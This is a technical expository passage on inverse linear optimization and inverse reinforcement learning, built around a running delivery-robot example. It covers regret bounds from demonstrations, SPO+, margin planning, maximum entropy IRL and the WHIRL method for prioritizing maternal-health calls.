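Suppose that each morning someone who knows the office well shows the delivery robot which plan to follow, and today they pick plan B. The engineers still don't know how bad a close pass is, but if the person chose well, B must score higher than A and C under the true weights. Enough such choices limit how much the robot can lose under those weights, although nobody can compute that loss. Most of the results come from inverse linear optimization, where the value of an option is a weighted sum of its known features.

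### Two losses and their sum

Write c* for the true weights, ĉ for the learned ones, x for the demonstrator's decision and x̂ for the decision that is best under ĉ. A decision is a list of feature amounts, so plan B is (6, 1), and its value is its inner product with the weights. There are two ways to compare the decisions:

suboptimality loss = ⟨ĉ, x̂ − x⟩

estimate loss = ⟨c*, x − x̂⟩

The suboptimality loss is how far the demonstrated decision falls short of the best one under the learned weights. The engineers can compute it because it depends only on their own weights and two decisions they know. The estimate loss is how far the learner's decision falls short of the demonstrated one under the true weights, c*, so nobody can compute it without knowing c*. If the demonstrator picked the best option, the estimate loss equals the learner's true regret.

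Adding the two gives an identity that Sakaue and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

⟨ĉ, x̂ − x⟩ + ⟨c*, x − x̂⟩ = ⟨ĉ − c*, x̂ − x⟩

With the learned weights (1, −1), the robot picks A, while the person picks B. Under the learned weights, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so the suboptimality loss is 1. Under the true weights (1, −2), A scores 2 and B scores 4, so the estimate loss is 2. On the right-hand side, the weights differ by (0, 1) and the decisions by (4, 3). The inner product of these differences is 3, which equals the sum of the two losses.

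The right-hand side still contains c*, so the identity doesn't make the regret computable. It is useful because online learning, a branch of machine learning about repeated prediction, has methods that keep sums of this form small.

### A good fit with the wrong plan

Minimizing the suboptimality loss, which the engineers can compute, does not guarantee low true regret. All-zero weights reduce this loss to zero because every plan then scores 0, but they give the robot no basis for choosing B over any other plan. Very small weights are nearly as bad. With weights (0.01, −0.01), the robot picks A and the suboptimality loss is only 0.01, but the true regret is still 2.

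Fixing the weight of a minute at 1 prevents this shrinking, but a good fit can still lead to a bad decision. If the learned penalty is 1.3 minutes per close pass, A scores 4.8 and B scores 4.7, so the suboptimality loss is 0.1 while the regret is 2. A poor fit can also lead to little regret. If the true penalty were 1.34, choosing A over B would cost only 0.02 minutes, but a learned penalty of 0 would have a suboptimality loss of 4. Kitaoka (2026) points out in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that an upper bound on one of these losses doesn't give an upper bound on the other.

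If x is best under c*, a bound on the sum of the suboptimality loss and the estimate loss also bounds each one. The suboptimality loss is never negative because x̂ is best under ĉ, and the estimate loss is never negative because x is best under c*, so neither can exceed the sum.

### How corrections bound the sum

Bärmann and colleagues found a way to bound the sum in 2017. The learner and demonstrator face a series of situations, each with its own set of options, and each round has four steps:

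1. The learner picks weights ĉ from an allowed set.
2. It sees the options and works out which decision x̂ is best under ĉ.
3. The demonstrator chooses x from the same options.
4. The learner subtracts a small multiple of the difference between the decisions, replacing ĉ with ĉ − η(x̂ − x). If the result is outside the allowed set, the learner moves it to the nearest point inside.

The update lowers the weight of any feature that the learner's decision had too much of. It is also a gradient descent step on the suboptimality loss, because x̂ − x is a subgradient of that loss (a slope that is defined even where the loss has a kink).

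The robot starts with a penalty of 1, with the weight of a minute fixed at 1 and η = 0.1. It picks A and the person picks B. A has 3 more close passes, so the penalty rises by 0.3 to 1.3. The robot picks A again the next day, and the penalty rises to 1.6. B now scores 4.4 and A scores 3.6, so the robot and the person agree and the updates stop. The penalty is still below 2, but the gap doesn't change which of these three plans scores highest.

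The error in the learned penalty may matter for other plans. Suppose that one day the robot can choose only between the old routine and a plan that saves 9 minutes with 5 close passes. At a penalty of 1.6 per close pass, the new plan scores 1, so the robot chooses it. Under the true weights the plan scores −1, so the person keeps the routine, and this correction raises the robot's penalty to 2.1.

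To see why this works in general, consider the squared distance between the learned and true weights after an update:

‖new ĉ − c*‖² = ‖ĉ − c*‖² − 2η⟨ĉ − c*, x̂ − x⟩ + η²‖x̂ − x‖²

The middle inner product is the sum of the two losses, so a round with a large combined loss moves the weights closer to the true weights, apart from a small last term due to the length of the step. In the robot's first round, the squared distance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.49. Moving the weights back into the allowed set can't increase the distance if the set is convex and contains c*.

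The squared distance starts out at no more than D², where D is the diameter of the allowed set, and can't fall below zero. Large losses therefore can't go on forever. Let K be the largest possible distance between two options in the same situation. Adding up T rounds gives

sum of both losses over T rounds ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTK²/2

and choosing η = D/(K√T) makes the right-hand side DK√T. The average loss per round is then at most DK/√T, which goes to zero. Bärmann and colleagues first proved the √T rate with multiplicative updates, which rescale the weights instead of subtracting from them, and added the gradient version later.

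The engineers can run this procedure without knowing c*, because the inequality holds whichever vector in the allowed set is the true one. They never find out what their regret is, only that it can't exceed the bound. The demonstrator's choices give them information about c* that they lacked when they scored the robot with its own learned reward.

Recorded true costs would not change the training updates unless training differentiates through the solver. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, discuss a training loss that is identical to the suboptimality loss and therefore has the same useless minimum at zero. One variant adds terms with the recorded true costs, which turns it into the sum of both losses. Without differentiation through the solver, the gradient of either version is the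 difference between the two decisions, so the added terms change only the value of the loss. A team with recorded costs can still track its regret during training and decide when to stop, while a team with only demonstrations has to rely on the theorem.

### From √T to a total that stops growing

A total of order √T still grows without limit. No method can do better in online learning in general, but here the demonstrator's choices are optimal for the same weights that define the regret, so each choice rules out many candidate weights. For example, a single choice of B limits the penalty to between 4/3 and 6.

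Besbes and colleagues used this to reduce the total to order d⁴ log T, where d is the number of features, and Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to d log T. Both methods track the region of weights that fit the choices so far and predict from its centre, and the description of that region gets longer with every demonstration. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimate that a round of Gollapudi and colleagues' method takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations. They also reach d log T, using the online Newton step, which takes smaller steps in directions where it has already made large corrections. Its work per round doesn't grow with T.

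They also compare learning from demonstrations with the stochastic linear bandit, a standard problem in which a learner sees a noisy reward for each action it takes. In the worst case, the bandit learner's regret must grow at least as fast as d√T. Watching someone choose optimally can therefore be more informative than receiving noisy rewards.

Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on T or restrict the options, but it grows exponentially with d. Others avoided the exponential growth by restricting the options. Sakaue and colleagues assume that the best option always beats the others by at least some gap Δ under the true weights, and their regret bound is of order 1/Δ². For the robot's three plans, the gap is 2. Kitaoka assumes only that some weight vector, not necessarily the true one, puts the demonstrated option ahead by a fixed margin in every situation. Such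 a margin always exists when the options are whole-number vectors and the best one is unique. It may be exponentially small in d, but his regret bound depends only on its logarithm. He also bounds the number of rounds in which the learner and demonstrator disagree.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) instead assumes that the option sets are M-convex, as they are, for example, when the task is to choose 5 items out of 20. The best choice then depends only on the order of the weights. A simple version of the method records which weights are known to be larger than which others, and makes at most d(d − 1)/2 mistakes.

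Work later in 2026 showed that avoiding the exponential growth doesn't require such restrictions. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, achieved total regret of order d for any closed and bounded option sets. The method chooses each action by a vote among a huge number of candidate weight vectors. It never selects one of them, so it wouldn't give the robot's engineers a reward model. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved the same order with a fast method that does output weights. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, then lowered the total to order √d with a randomized method, and *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) achieved order √d with a deterministic, polynomial-time method.

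A simple example shows why √d is the limit when the true weight vector has length 1. Suppose all d weights have size 1/√d but unknown signs. In round i, the learner chooses between plus and minus one unit of feature i. Earlier rounds contain no information about that weight's sign, so the learner guesses wrong half the time and loses 2/√d when it does. Its average total loss over d rounds is therefore √d. If each weight could be as large as 1, the same argument would give d, so lower bounds of order d in other papers don't contradict the newest results.

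| Work | Total regret over T rounds | Condition on the options | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | none | light |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | none | grows with T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | none | grows with T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, Newton step | d log T | none | about d², plus a projection |
| Sakaue and colleagues, gap | 1/Δ² | gap Δ between best and other options | light |
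| Oki and Sakaue | d log d | M-convex | heavy, because it computes a centre of gravity |
| Kitaoka | d², times factors for the size of the options | fixed margin | about d² plus a projection, only after mistakes |
| Dewasurendra | d | none | exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | none | about d² |
| Sakaue | √d on average | none | no polynomial-time version known |
| *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* | √d | none | about d² + Td on average |

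Every method also has to find its own best option in each round, a step the last column leaves out. The last three results date from September and October 2026, so few people have had time to check the proofs.

The constants are moderate. The bound on total regret in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* is about 12.8√d, where d is the number of features and the weights and options have length at most 1. With 100 features, the bound is 128. A learner can lose at most 2 in one round, so its total regret would never exceed the loss from 64 of the worst possible mistakes, however many rounds it ran.

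The theorem doesn't limit when those mistakes happen, though. A robot could match its demonstrator's choices for years and then make a large mistake the first time it faces a new kind of option. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) show that if the situations are random draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret in round t is at most d/t times a constant that depends on the scale of the problem. With 10 features (d = 10), it is at most 1% of that constant in round 1,000.

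### What has to be true of the demonstrator

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that the choices themselves can't fully confirm.

The demonstrator has to choose optimally. Otherwise the estimate loss compares the robot with the person instead of the best plan, and can be negative. The bounds extend to imperfect choices, but they then grow with the total amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best plan.

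The objective has to be linear in the features. If the second close pass of the same person is much worse than the first, a fixed penalty per pass is wrong, and the engineers need a separate feature for repeated passes.

The learner also has to know which options the demonstrator had. Suppose the person picked plan B because plan A needed a lift that was out of order. If the robot doesn't know the lift was out of order, it will conclude that the person minds close passes more than they do. In an MDP, the options are the occupancy measures that the dynamics allow, so errors in the learned dynamics can cause errors in the learned reward.

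Finally, the allowed set has to contain the true weights. If the person also cares about noise and no feature measures it, there may be no weights that explain all the choices, and the engineers might notice that no candidates are left. But finding weights that fit every choice doesn't prove the assumptions, since the person might have avoided noisy plans in a way that looks like a dislike of close passes.

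The online guarantee also requires a demonstration in every round, even when the robot was already right, so in practice the person has to keep choosing a plan every morning.

### Weights that depend on the situation

So far the true weights have been the same in every round, but they often vary with circumstances. For example, a close pass may be worse at lunchtime, when people carry hot drinks. In contextual inverse optimization, a model predicts the weights from features of the situation. It learns from past situations, their options and the solutions someone chose. This looks much like decision-focused learning, except that nobody recorded the past objectives.

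In *Maximum Optimality Margin*, Sun, Liu and Li (2023) ran earlier online methods with zero among the allowed parameters, and the predictions drifted towards zero and became useless. This doesn't contradict the guarantees above, which assume that one weight vector in the allowed set explains every choice. When no model fits all the data, the corrections partly cancel, and shrinking the weights is an easy way to lower the suboptimality loss. Requiring the weights to have length 1 would prevent the shrinking but make the training problem non-convex and much harder to solve.

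Sun and colleagues solve this by requiring a margin. In the robot example, the demonstrated plan, B, should beat each alternative by at least 1 point. Training penalizes any shortfall and adds a small penalty for large weights. With all-zero weights, B falls short by 1 against both A and C, for a total of 2. With the true weights, B leads by 2 and 4, so there is no shortfall. For the linear programs they study, it is enough to check the directions that lead away from the chosen corner, and the training problem remains convex.

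If some linear model satisfies the margin in every case, they prove that the trained model reproduces the demonstrator's decision in a new case with probability at least 1 − C/√T, where T is now the number of training examples. The constant C is at least 28, so the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 800 examples. When no linear model satisfies the margin, they can bound only the suboptimality loss. They conjecture that bounding the estimate loss would need stronger assumptions about the linear programs.

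Their experiments are more encouraging than the theory. They generated shortest-path problems on a 5 × 5 grid whose edge costs depended on six features, and compared methods trained on the true costs with their margin method, which was trained only on the best paths. When the costs were exactly linear in the features, ordinary regression on the true costs did best. When the relationship was strongly curved, the margin method had the lowest regret. Regression's fit depended heavily on very expensive edges, which no good path uses. The margin method had an advantage here because the best paths don't include the size of those costs.

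Another way to deal with zero weights is to smooth the loss. The suboptimality loss belongs to a family called Fenchel–Young losses, which have the form

L(c; x) = max over x′ of [⟨c, x′⟩ − Ω(x′)] + Ω(x) − ⟨c, x⟩

where Ω is a penalty on decisions. If Ω is zero for every available option, this is the suboptimality loss. If the decisions are probabilities of choosing each plan and Ω is the negative entropy, it becomes the logistic loss, which for the robot is log(e^A + e^B + e^C) minus the score of B, with each letter standing for that plan's score.

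The logistic loss is 1.10 for all-zero weights and 0.14 for the true ones, so all-zero weights no longer minimize the loss. But it still isn't a decision loss, because the weights (1, −1.3), which lead to the wrong plan, have a lower loss (0.75) than the weights (0.1, −0.2), which lead to the right one (0.91).

*An Inverse Optimization Approach to Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Hikima and Kamiyama, 2025) extends the contextual approach to problems with whole-number decisions. Its method predicts the weights for each training case, adds random noise, and finds the nearest weights that would make the recorded solution optimal. It then refits the model to these corrected weights and repeats.

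Hikima and Kamiyama tested their method on a knapsack problem with 20 items whose values depended on five features, using 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. After ten passes through the training data, the model's selections lost 9.8% of the best possible value on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. They describe the method as competitive with several that train on the true values, though one of those did best on a second task, matching publications. Their method took about 53 seconds per pass on the knapsack problem, compared with about 2 seconds for most of the others. It also requires recorded solutions that are exactly optimal, and they leave noisy ones to future work.

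In both experiments the researchers could report regret because they had generated the true costs or values. Engineers with only a record of people's choices can't do that, but they can hold some cases out of training and count how often the model's choice matches the person's. If the demonstrator chose optimally, every match has zero regret. Suppose the model matches the person in 95% of these cases, and the engineers are confident that no mismatch has a regret above the equivalent of 10 minutes. The average regret in those cases is then at most half a minute. Only the 95% comes from the data, since the 10-minute limit is the engineers' judgment about the true weights.

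## Is inverse reinforcement learning already decision-focused?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from observed behaviour. Its best-known methods propose a reward, plan with it, compare the plan with what a person did, and then correct the reward. Since the planner is already in the training loop, IRL may look like decision-focused learning under an older name. Three tests help to decide whether it is:

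1. Does training run the planner on the learned reward?
2. Does the loss score the reward by the decisions it leads to?
3. Does the loss measure those decisions by their worth under the true objective?

Wang and colleagues' method for parks passes all three tests because the log contains the true reward. Self-scored regret passes the first two but is useless because it is zero for every reward. A learner without the true reward therefore needs another way to judge its decisions. IRL uses the demonstrator's behaviour, and IRL methods differ in how they compare the planned behaviour with the demonstrator's.

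### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the robot example. In an MDP, the feature counts of a policy are the average discounted totals of each feature. Write x for the demonstrator's counts, x̂ for the learner's and c* for the true weights. A policy's return is the inner product of its counts with c*, so the learner falls short of the demonstrator by

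⟨c*, x⟩ − ⟨c*, x̂⟩ = ⟨c*, x − x̂⟩ ≤ ‖c*‖ · ‖x − x̂‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The left-hand side is the estimate loss, which nobody can compute without c*. But the engineers can compute ‖x − x̂‖, the gap in feature counts, and if they can also bound the length of c*, they can bound the true return they are losing.

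Suppose the person follows plan B, with counts (6, 1), and the robot follows plan A, with counts (10, 4). The gap in counts is (−4, −3), which has length 5. The true weights (1, −2) have length √5, so the robot loses at most 5√5 ≈ 11.2. It actually loses 2. The bound is loose because it covers every weight vector of that length, including those of a person who dislikes saving time. One such vector would produce a loss of 11.2, so no tighter bound is possible without more information about the weights. Reducing the gap in feature counts therefore reduces the largest possible loss for weights of a given length.

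Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this by alternating between guessing weights and planning. Each guess is the weight vector of length 1 under which the demonstrator beats all the plans found so far by the widest margin. The planner then finds the best plan for those weights and adds it to the list.

If the robot's list starts with plan C, the first guess at the weights points from C's counts towards B's and is about (0.99, 0.16). This guess rewards close passes, so the planner chooses A. The second guess, which has to rank B above both A and C, is about (0.37, −0.93), or a penalty of 2.5 minutes per close pass. The planner now chooses B, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The engineers have the right plan, although the true penalty is 2 minutes. Abbeel and Ng give a similar guarantee for the general case. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but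 it finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that unknown reward. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states.

The guarantee applies to the policy, not the learned weights. If the person alternated between B and C, their average counts would be (3, 0.5). None of the three plans has those counts, so the robot would also have to alternate to match them. An engineer who planned with only the learned weights would get a single plan, and its counts would differ from the person's.

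Feature matching runs the planner during training and scores the learned reward by the resulting behaviour. This limits how much worse that behaviour can be than the demonstrator's, although feature matching never measures how good the behaviour is.

### Margins that grow with the mistake

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to choose routes the way an operator would. An operator can usually recognize a good route, but translating terrain features into penalties by hand takes a lot of tuning. Their method looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every other route by a margin, which is larger for routes that differ more from the demonstration.

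The designer defines the difference with a penalty ℓ for each state and action, such as 1 for every map cell that the demonstrator did not visit. If y is the occupancy measure of a candidate route, y_D is that of the demonstration and r̂ is the learned reward, the loss is

max over y of [ℓ·y + (r̂·y − r̂·y_D)]

and training adds a small penalty on large weights. The second part is the learned advantage of the candidate over the demonstration. To find the maximum, the planner solves the problem with the reward r̂ + ℓ, which pays it extra for deviating from the demonstration. The update then moves the weights away from the feature counts of the route it finds and towards the demonstrated ones. If ℓ were zero, this would be the suboptimality loss. A positive penalty keeps all-zero weights from achieving a zero loss, as Sun and colleagues' margin did.

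Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard route planner, for the planning step. In one experiment, they trained on two kinds of example route in the same map region, one that kept to the road and one meant to be harder to observe. In a separate region, A* planned routes in the matching style under each learned reward. They also report that smoothing the penalty, so that routes close to the demonstration count as nearly right, worked somewhat better than counting unvisited cells.

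Eleven years later, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, arrived at a very similar loss for problems with recorded costs. Their starting point was regret, which they call the SPO loss. Regret changes in jumps, so they replaced it with an upper bound, the SPO+ loss, which is convex in the prediction. For true costs c, predicted costs ĉ and the best decision y* under the true costs, it is

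max over y of [c·y − 2ĉ·y] + 2ĉ·y* − c·y*

To compare it with margin planning, replace each cost with a negative reward, so that c = −r and ĉ = −r̂. Rearranging gives

max over y of [(r·y* − r·y) + 2(r̂·y − r̂·y*)]

The first part is the true regret of candidate y, and the second is twice its learned advantage over the truly best decision. Both losses are therefore the worst case, over candidates, of a penalty plus a learned advantage over a reference decision. The penalty is true regret in SPO+ and a mismatch measure chosen by the designer in margin planning.

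Suppose the robot's plan A passes through 6 corridors that plan B avoids, plan C passes through 1 such corridor, and the designer uses the number of these corridors as the mismatch. With learned weights of (1, −1), the two losses are as follows.

| Plan | Learned advantage over B | True regret | SPO+ total | Corridors not in B | Margin planning total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
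| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −5 | 4 | 4 − 2 × 5 = −6 | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The SPO+ loss is 4 and the margin planning loss is 7. A is the worst candidate under both losses, so both updates push the weights away from A and towards B. The penalties matter more when the model is too simple to be right in every situation. Margin planning then penalizes A more than C because it counts 6 corridors for A and 1 for C, even though C is twice as bad as A by the true reward.

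The factor of 2 in SPO+ only changes the scale of the learned reward. If we write r̃ for 2r̂, SPO+ has exactly the form of the margin loss, and doubling a reward doesn't change which plan is best. With the factor, the learned reward can be half as large, which matters if training also penalizes large weights. Elmachtoub and Grigas drop the factor in one proof, where they show that with two options SPO+ reduces to the hinge loss, the margin-based loss behind support vector machines. They obtain max{0, 1 − cĉ} for a true label c of 1 or −1, but their definition of SPO+ gives max{0, 1 − 2cĉ}, which is the hinge loss evaluated at 2ĉ.

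SPO+ is an upper bound on regret because the decision that the planner picks under r̂ is one of the candidates in its maximum. That decision is the best one under r̂, so its learned advantage over y* can't be negative, and the maximum is at least its true regret. The same reasoning shows that the loss in margin planning is at least the mismatch of the planned route. Ratliff and colleagues call this mismatch the planning loss and describe it as the loss they truly care about. They state that if some weight vector satisfies all the margins, the total planning loss over n online rounds grows no faster than about √(n log n). This bounds how much the robot's routes differ from the teacher's, but it bounds regret only if the mismatch penalty reflects how much true reward the mistakes lose.

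Engineers can sometimes choose such a penalty. Suppose they know that a close pass is as bad as losing somewhere between 1.5 and 3 minutes. Plan B is best throughout that range. Plan A's regret is at most 5, which it reaches at the top of the range, and plan C's is at most 4.5, which it reaches at the bottom. If the engineers use 5 and 4.5 as the mismatch of A and C, the margin loss can't be smaller than the true regret, wherever in the range the true value lies. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a less formal version of this, marking certain states and actions as poor choices so that the demonstrated route has to beat routes that include them by more.

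With recorded costs, Elmachtoub and Grigas can prove more than an upper bound. If the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, and the learner knows the full distribution, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes expected regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) extends this to models that only come close to the minimum, by bounding their excess regret in terms of their excess SPO+ loss. These results have no counterpart for a penalty based on corridors, because the number of corridors two routes share may have nothing to do with what people want.

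### The probability of what the person did

People don't always choose the same route, even when nothing has changed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the single best plan with a probability for each one. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory with feature counts x is

P(x) = exp(⟨ĉ, x⟩) / Σ exp(⟨ĉ, x′⟩)

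where the sum runs over all possible trajectories x′. Among all distributions with the same average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes as little as possible beyond those counts. Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the demonstrated trajectories, log P(x), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

demonstrated feature counts − average feature counts under P

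If the model's average number of close passes is higher than the person's, the gradient step lowers the weight on close passes. When the robot's engineers start from weights of (1, −1), the model assigns probabilities of 73% to plan A, 27% to B and 0.2% to C. Its average counts are (8.9, 3.2), while the person's are (6, 1), so the gradient is (−2.9, −2.2). A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.71, −1.22). The penalty is then 1.7 minutes per close pass, which is enough to make B the best plan.

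For a choice among three plans, the negative log-likelihood is the logistic loss from inverse optimization. Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to trajectories through a road network and fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxis. A city has too many possible trajectories to list, so training computes the average counts with a recursion over states, much as an ordinary planner computes values. Training therefore runs a planner, although a soft one that gives better plans more probability instead of always choosing the best.

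The gradient is zero at the maximum of the likelihood, so the model's average counts equal the demonstrated ones and Abbeel and Ng's bound applies. This is why Ziebart and colleagues can offer the same performance guarantees as the earlier methods. But the guarantee covers only the random policy that the model describes, not the best plan under the learned reward, which engineers may be tempted to deploy instead. Suppose a person followed A on 50% of days, B on 40% and C on 10%, for an average true reward of 2.6. The fitted model reproduces these percentages with weights of about (0.28, −0.30). An exact planner with the same weights always chooses A and earns a true reward of only 2.

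The gradient is simple because the log-likelihood suits this particular soft planner. Other IRL methods score the planned policy in a different way, for example by the squared distance between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's. They then need to know how the policy changes with the reward weights, which is the derivative through the planner that decision-focused learning also uses. For the robot's soft planner, the derivative of each plan's probability is

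dP(x)/dĉ = P(x) · (x − average counts)

If the engineers knew the true reward of each plan, they could compute the gradient of the true average reward by multiplying the rewards by these derivatives and adding the results. At weights of (1, −1), that gradient is (−1.5, −1.2), which points in almost the same direction as the likelihood gradient. Imitating the person and improving the decision require nearly the same correction here because the person chose the best plan and A is the only serious alternative.

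The two goals differ when the model has to make some mistakes. Suppose the person always chooses B, and compare two policies that each choose B 90% of the time. One chooses A the rest of the time and the other chooses C. Both give every demonstration a probability of 0.9, so they have the same likelihood, but A has a true regret of 2 and C has a true regret of 4.

| Policy | Probability of each demonstration | Length of the gap in feature counts | Expected regret if a pass costs 2 minutes | Expected regret if a pass costs 5 minutes |
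|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 90%, A 10% | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| B 90%, C 10% | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Weights of about (1.66, −2.94) produce the first policy and weights of about (0.97, −3.63) produce the second, except that the remaining plan has a probability below 0.1%. An exact planner would choose B under either set of weights, so the difference matters only if the robot picks plans at random with the model's probabilities. Similar trade-offs arise with an exact planner if the model is too simple to produce the correct choice in every building.

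Which of the two policies is better depends on the true weights, as the last column shows. If a close pass were as bad as 5 extra minutes, the policy that sometimes chooses A would do 11 times as much harm as the one that sometimes chooses C. The likelihood and the gap in feature counts would not change, since neither depends on the true weights. If the person sometimes chose A or C, the likelihood would distinguish between the policies, but it would be higher for the one whose deviations resembled the person's, even if the other's did less harm.

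None of this is a defect if the aim is prediction. Ziebart and colleagues describe their approach in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* as a probabilistic model for predicting human decisions. A model used to guess where a driver is heading should assign accurate probabilities to all the routes, whatever each route is worth to the driver.

### A learned reward for service calls

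IRL and decision-focused learning have come closest together in the Indian maternal health programme in which SAHELI chooses whom to call. SAHELI's model assigns the same reward to every woman's listening. Staff at ARMMAN, which runs the programme, told researchers that this gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications, although low-risk mothers have other sources of help. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced WHIRL, a method for learning a separate reward for each mother in each state.

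The researchers used ten weeks of data from 2021 on 2,127 mothers in Mumbai, who together received 71 personal calls a week. They first learned the dynamics by grouping mothers with similar listening patterns, then kept the dynamics fixed while learning the rewards.

Because nobody can demonstrate the right choice among 2,127 mothers every week, a manager looks at summary statistics and gives a general instruction, such as to move calls from mothers with risk scores of 0 and 1 to those with scores of 2 and 3. The score adds one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. A program then edits the log of past calls, moving calls from the lower-risk group to randomly chosen mothers in the higher-risk group. The edited log serves as the expert's behaviour.

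WHIRL computes the Whittle index of each mother from her estimated dynamics and current reward, and turns the indices into call probabilities with a smooth cut-off. It then adjusts the rewards R to raise the log-likelihood L of the calls in the edited log:

dL/dR = dL/dπ · dπ/dW · dW/dR

where π is the calling policy and W stands for the indices. Wang, Verma and colleagues had differentiated through the same indices and cut-off to train a model of the dynamics. As Jain and colleagues point out, they needed a new evaluation function because they were learning rewards, and they chose the likelihood of the expert's actions. The two methods share almost all their machinery, but one scores a policy by recorded outcomes and the other by its agreement with a manager's instruction.

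The researchers compared the learned rewards with a hand-made alternative that assigned 0.3 for a low-risk mother whether or not she listened, and 1 for a high-risk mother who listened and 0 for one who didn't. They simulated each policy 60 times. Under the hand-made rewards, 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever receiving a call, compared with only 7 under the learned rewards. This may be partly because the program spread calls at random among high-risk mothers when it edited the log, so any policy that fits the edited log well has to spread them too.

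More calls did not always lead to much more listening. When the manager's instruction capped the number of moved calls at 30 a week, high-risk mothers received 18% more calls and listened to 0.3% more messages. When it directed calls to mothers who were likely to respond to a call, those mothers received 260% more calls and listened to 11% more messages. Whether 0.3% more listening among high-risk mothers justifies moving calls away from other mothers depends on what ARMMAN values, and the likelihood doesn't measure that.

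All these figures come from simulations with the estimated dynamics, and the researchers say more work is needed before deployment. They could compare the learned policy with the policy for the true rewards only on synthetic problems. In a problem with two people and three time steps, WHIRL came closer to the true-reward policy than maximum entropy IRL and a Bayesian method did, and the other two became too slow to use with more than six people. For real mothers, Jain and colleagues propose that the manager look at a simulation of the new policy and either approve it or give another instruction. This check, like a decision loss, is based on the decisions themselves, but the manager makes it by eye and only after the rewards have been trained.

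### Yes by one definition, no by another

A broad definition of decision-focused learning covers much of IRL. Besides regret, Mandi and colleagues allow losses that compare the model's decision with an observed optimal decision when the data contain decisions but not parameters. Feature matching and margin planning fit that description well, and maximum entropy IRL fits it if a probability distribution over trajectories counts as a decision.

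There is also a practical case for calling inverse reinforcement learning decision-focused. If the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the features are right and the learner matches the demonstrator closely, then the learner's regret under the true reward is small, and the engineers never need to know the true weights. A two-stage learner that fits the reward accurately and then plans would not do much better in the same building.

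| Method | What training compares the planned behaviour with | What a small loss implies about true regret |
|---|---|---|
| Self-scored regret | The best plan under the learned reward | Nothing |
| SPO+ | The best decision under recorded costs | Regret is no larger than the loss |
| Feature matching | The demonstrator's feature counts | Regret is small if the demonstrator's is small and the true weights have limited length |
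| Margin planning | The demonstrated route, with the designer's penalty for deviating | The same as for feature matching, but only if the penalty is at least as large as the true cost of each deviation |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The demonstrated trajectories | The same as for feature matching, for the random policy, if its feature counts match |
| WHIRL | The calls in the edited log | No proven bound |

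The argument that IRL is not already decision-focused rests on where its losses put a model's unavoidable errors. A decision loss shifts them to where they harm decisions least, as in the van example. The IRL losses shift them to where they change the feature counts least, where the designer's penalty is lowest, or where they make the demonstrations least surprising, which may not be where errors do little harm to decisions.

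In the vast majority of IRL work, the inferred reward is mainly a mathematical intermediary for mimicking the demonstrator, as Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) observe in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They distinguish imitation learning, which tries to copy an expert's actions, from apprenticeship learning, which tries to match the expert's return under a reward that the learner doesn't know. Apprenticeship learning has the same goal as decision-focused learning, apart from the demonstrator's own regret. But its loss still depends on what the demonstrator did, so a robot would be penalized for deviating from the person's plan even if it found a better one.

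## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes?

Suppose the person who shows the delivery robot its plan is always in a hurry. They pick plan A on nine mornings out of ten and plan B on the tenth, even though A is worth 2 and B is worth 4 by their own true weights.

If the log contained those true rewards, the person's mistakes would do little harm. Off-policy evaluation would value "always A" at 2 and "always B" at 4, so a decision loss would favour the plan the person rarely chose. The evaluation depends on how often the person picked each plan, not on their reasons, which is why Wang and colleagues could learn from logs of random patrols.

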